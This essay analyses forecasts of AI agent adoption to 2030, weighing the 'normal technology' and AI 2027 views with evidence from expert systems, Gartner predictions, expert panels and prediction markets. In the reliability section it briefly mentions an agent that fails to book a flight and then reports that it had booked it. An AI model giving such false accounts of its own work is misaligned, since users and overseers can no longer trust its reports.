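Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet, both of which changed a great deal. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people and institutions can adapt only so fast, whatever AI can do, and that diffusion therefore takes decades. Some of their evidence comes from about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, largely because complex models fail in ways that are hard to catch. One tool for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it look accurate in tests but didn't help it give an early warning.

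The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks forecasters should watch the most aggressive adopters instead of these. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that such users set the pace of adoption, and that AI is "near-trivial to integrate" because people can consult it much as they would a colleague. AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most in the group's scenario. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. The group expects AI to start improving itself between 2027 and 2035, and then to help remove the remaining obstacles to adoption, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

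This dispute is partly about what counts as use. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys probably asked different doctors different questions. Neither measured how many doctors let software act by itself on a patient's record, which would be the closest comparison to using an agent.

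A third view is that no past technology is a good comparison for AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that earlier inventions gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, while AI does some of the thinking. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But it objects that slow adoption by institutions reveals little about the technology itself. It therefore hardly disagrees with them about what to expect in 2030, though it disagrees strongly about where AI is heading.

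The third view is also hard to turn into a forecast. If no past case counts, Laplace's rule gives 1/2 for every question. It would give agents a 50% chance of reaching half of large businesses and a 50% chance of reaching nine-tenths, which is consistent only if adoption can't end up between those two levels. People who reject one comparison tend to choose another. The same essay suggests social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years instead of decades. Doubts about the comparisons can also be reasons to expect slower adoption. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks that society resists change more than it did in earlier industrial revolutions and that AI has given most people few tangible new goods.

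### How far apart the forecasts are for 2030

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and three members of the *AI 2027* team set out what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides expected diffusion to stay "fairly gradual" until strong AGI arrived, as industries slowly became convinced that AI was reliable and developed new ways of working with it. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

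They also thought AI would probably be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. That already looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in geometry. Capability has again moved faster than forecasters expected, but this doesn't show that businesses will let AI agents handle refunds any sooner.

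The main disagreement about 2030 is therefore over how soon strong AGI will arrive. Three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Suppose a yes-or-no question about 2030 has a 90% chance of resolving yes if strong AGI arrives in time to affect it, and a 30% chance otherwise. Someone who gives strong AGI a 30% chance of arriving in time should answer 48% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3). Someone who gives it a 2% chance should answer 31%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how people with very different expectations for the century can differ by only 17 points on a question about the next four years.

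### Which of the old obstacles remain

The hardest cost to reduce in expert systems was writing rules, and language models have removed most of it. An agent can read a bank's lending policy without a knowledge engineer to translate it. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that much of what an organisation knows is not in any document, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each company. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) proposes paying people to let an AI company record them at work, then training the next model on the recordings. This resembles the interviews with experts that were used to build expert systems, except that the AI company can spread the cost over all its customers. It would work better for tasks that many companies share than for one company's unwritten habits. Overall, the expert-system record probably overstates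 what it costs to teach an agent a job.

Reliability is a more persistent problem. An agent that does well on average can still make mistakes no human travel agent would, such as getting lost on a website, failing to book a flight and then reporting that it had booked it. According to Asterisk, both sides expect AI to become reliable enough for work that a person can check. But *AI 2027* expects these flaws will probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take much longer.

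Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for slow adoption is self-driving cars, which developed slowly because engineers couldn't expand testing until the cars were safe. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so progress was slow because the software needed so much data, and future AI may need less. Even if it does, a company deciding whether to trust an agent still needs a record of its mistakes. If a serious error happens once in 10,000 tasks, a department that handles 200 tasks a week will take almost a year, on average, to see the first one, however quickly the agent learned the job.

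Companies also need to know who pays for mistakes. Many doctors and lawyers started using chatbots without asking anyone, which suggests that AI can bypass institutions. This precedent is weaker for agents, because an employee can't privately give one permission to change the company's accounts. Greater reliability would reduce the cost of mistakes. If a wrong refund costs $500 to correct, an agent that makes one in every 100 tasks costs the company an average of $5 a task, and one that makes one in every 10,000 costs it 5 cents. A supplier or insurer might be willing to cover 5 cents a task. Injuries and wrongful arrests cost far more, and courts and legislators will help decide who pays for them.

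The need to reorganise factories delayed the gains from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI tends to speed up parts of a process that earlier technology had already made fast, and leaves the real bottlenecks in place. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) don't regard the current pace as fixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they want researchers to treat such bottlenecks as things to reform. A new company can organise itself around agents from the start, much as a new factory could put each machine on its own motor, but most businesses that will have 250 employees in 2030 already exist.

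### Can agents install themselves?

An AI agent can write the code that connects it to an old database, test the connection and draft new instructions for the staff. With earlier technologies, people had to do this kind of work, such as redesigning factories around electric motors or interviewing experts to build expert systems. If agents do it well enough, the history of those technologies will be a poor guide to how quickly agents are adopted, because agents would be doing much of the work that used to slow adoption.

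Suppose it takes 1,000 hours to introduce agents in a claims department. Of these, 600 are technical work, such as connecting systems and moving data, and 400 are spent agreeing on who is responsible, getting approval and retraining people. If agents cut the technical hours by 90%, the total falls to 460, so the company finishes 2.2 times as fast. Even if the technical work took no time, it would finish only 2.5 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's forecast therefore depends on AI also speeding up the other 400 hours, while Narayanan and Kapoor's depends on people still needing most of those hours.

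theahura sees no task that people can do and AI can't eventually learn, including managing other AIs, and considers this the only fundamental disagreement left. That overlooks a different kind of limit. A manager who might lose a job to the agent, or go to court over its mistakes, may want three meetings before approving it, even if the agent could run all three.

AI companies' own behaviour is mixed evidence on how easily customers can integrate AI. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, so AI was already doing much of the technical work there. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor manufacturer John Deere to help them use its models. It would have little reason to do so if integration were nearly trivial. Two changes would be good evidence for the AI Futures Project's view: customers needing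 fewer of these engineers, or less time passing between a company's purchase of an agent and the first week the agent works without supervision.

Self-acceleration would matter most in AI research. Kapoor and colleagues had agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research, so this result may not last. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, now says that the normal-technology framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. This condition makes the view more reasonable but harder to refute, because its supporters could blame a wrong forecast on the discontinuity.

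### Forecasts for the next few years

Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. If companies cancel 40% in two and a half years at a constant rate, they cancel about 18% of the remaining projects each year, and 36% would survive for five years. That is close to the third that Gill found for expert systems.

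The comparison makes expert systems look slightly better than it should, because Gill followed systems already reported as successes, whereas Gartner described most agent projects as early experiments. Most of those projects probably cost little to abandon. In a poll of 3,412 people at a Gartner webinar in January 2025, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% said it had invested conservatively. A 40% cancellation rate would therefore be only weak evidence against wide adoption by 2030. An 80% rate would be stronger evidence, especially if companies weren't replacing the cancelled projects. Part of Gartner's reasoning is also out of date, because it relied on models' inability to follow complicated instructions over time, and models have improved a great deal since.

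Gartner's other forecasts are less useful. In June it predicted that 33% of business applications would include agents by 2028. In August 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that "up to 40%" would include agents designed for particular tasks by 2026. The second figure is higher and its target date is two years earlier, although it seems to cover a narrower kind of agent. "Up to 40%" is also consistent with any result from zero to 40%. Both forecasts cover agents that suppliers include in their products, even if nobody uses them. Gartner also complained that suppliers were relabelling chatbots as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine. With enough relabelling, both forecasts could come true without any change in how people work.

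It also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. To score this prediction, someone would have to define what counts as a decision and count how many decisions people make at work in a day.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks better questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in AI, industry, economics and policy. In a later round, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success. This forecast may prove too cautious, because AI agents already often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day, although "often" is a lower standard than 80%.

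The same experts are much more cautious than *AI 2027* about AI that can replace people generally. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a rough probability of 20% by 2039, whereas the three *AI 2027* forecasters all considered strong AGI at least 50% likely by 2035. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

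In one question, the institute reported experts' answers as probabilities, although it had asked them to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that an expert who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario would answer 30%, and so would an expert who was 99% sure. The objection doesn't apply to forecasts of measurable quantities.

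The panel's best adoption forecast is of this kind. It is for the percentage of American work hours that generative AI will assist, according to a future version of the St. Louis Fed's study or a similar one. The median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, reproduces the question.

The share was 4.1% in the second half of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, so the forecast for 2025 was probably a little low and the one for 2027 looks about right. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will be about 11% or 12% in 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will be between 17% and 19%. The experts therefore expect exponential growth to continue. Forecasters of expert-system sales made the same mistake-prone assumption and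 were wrong, but they expected growth of 86% a year, compared with about 28% here. Manifold's traders, who bet with play money, are less certain than a single median suggests. They give a 31% chance that the share will be below 15%, and about 20% to outcomes outside the listed ranges, which stop at 50%.

Even a correct forecast that 18% of work hours will be AI-assisted would not show how widely agents are used. Someone who asks a chatbot for help all afternoon adds several hours to the total, but an agent that processes refunds overnight adds none, because nobody is at work. If companies move from chatbots to agents that need little supervision, the share of assisted hours could level off while the use of agents keeps growing.
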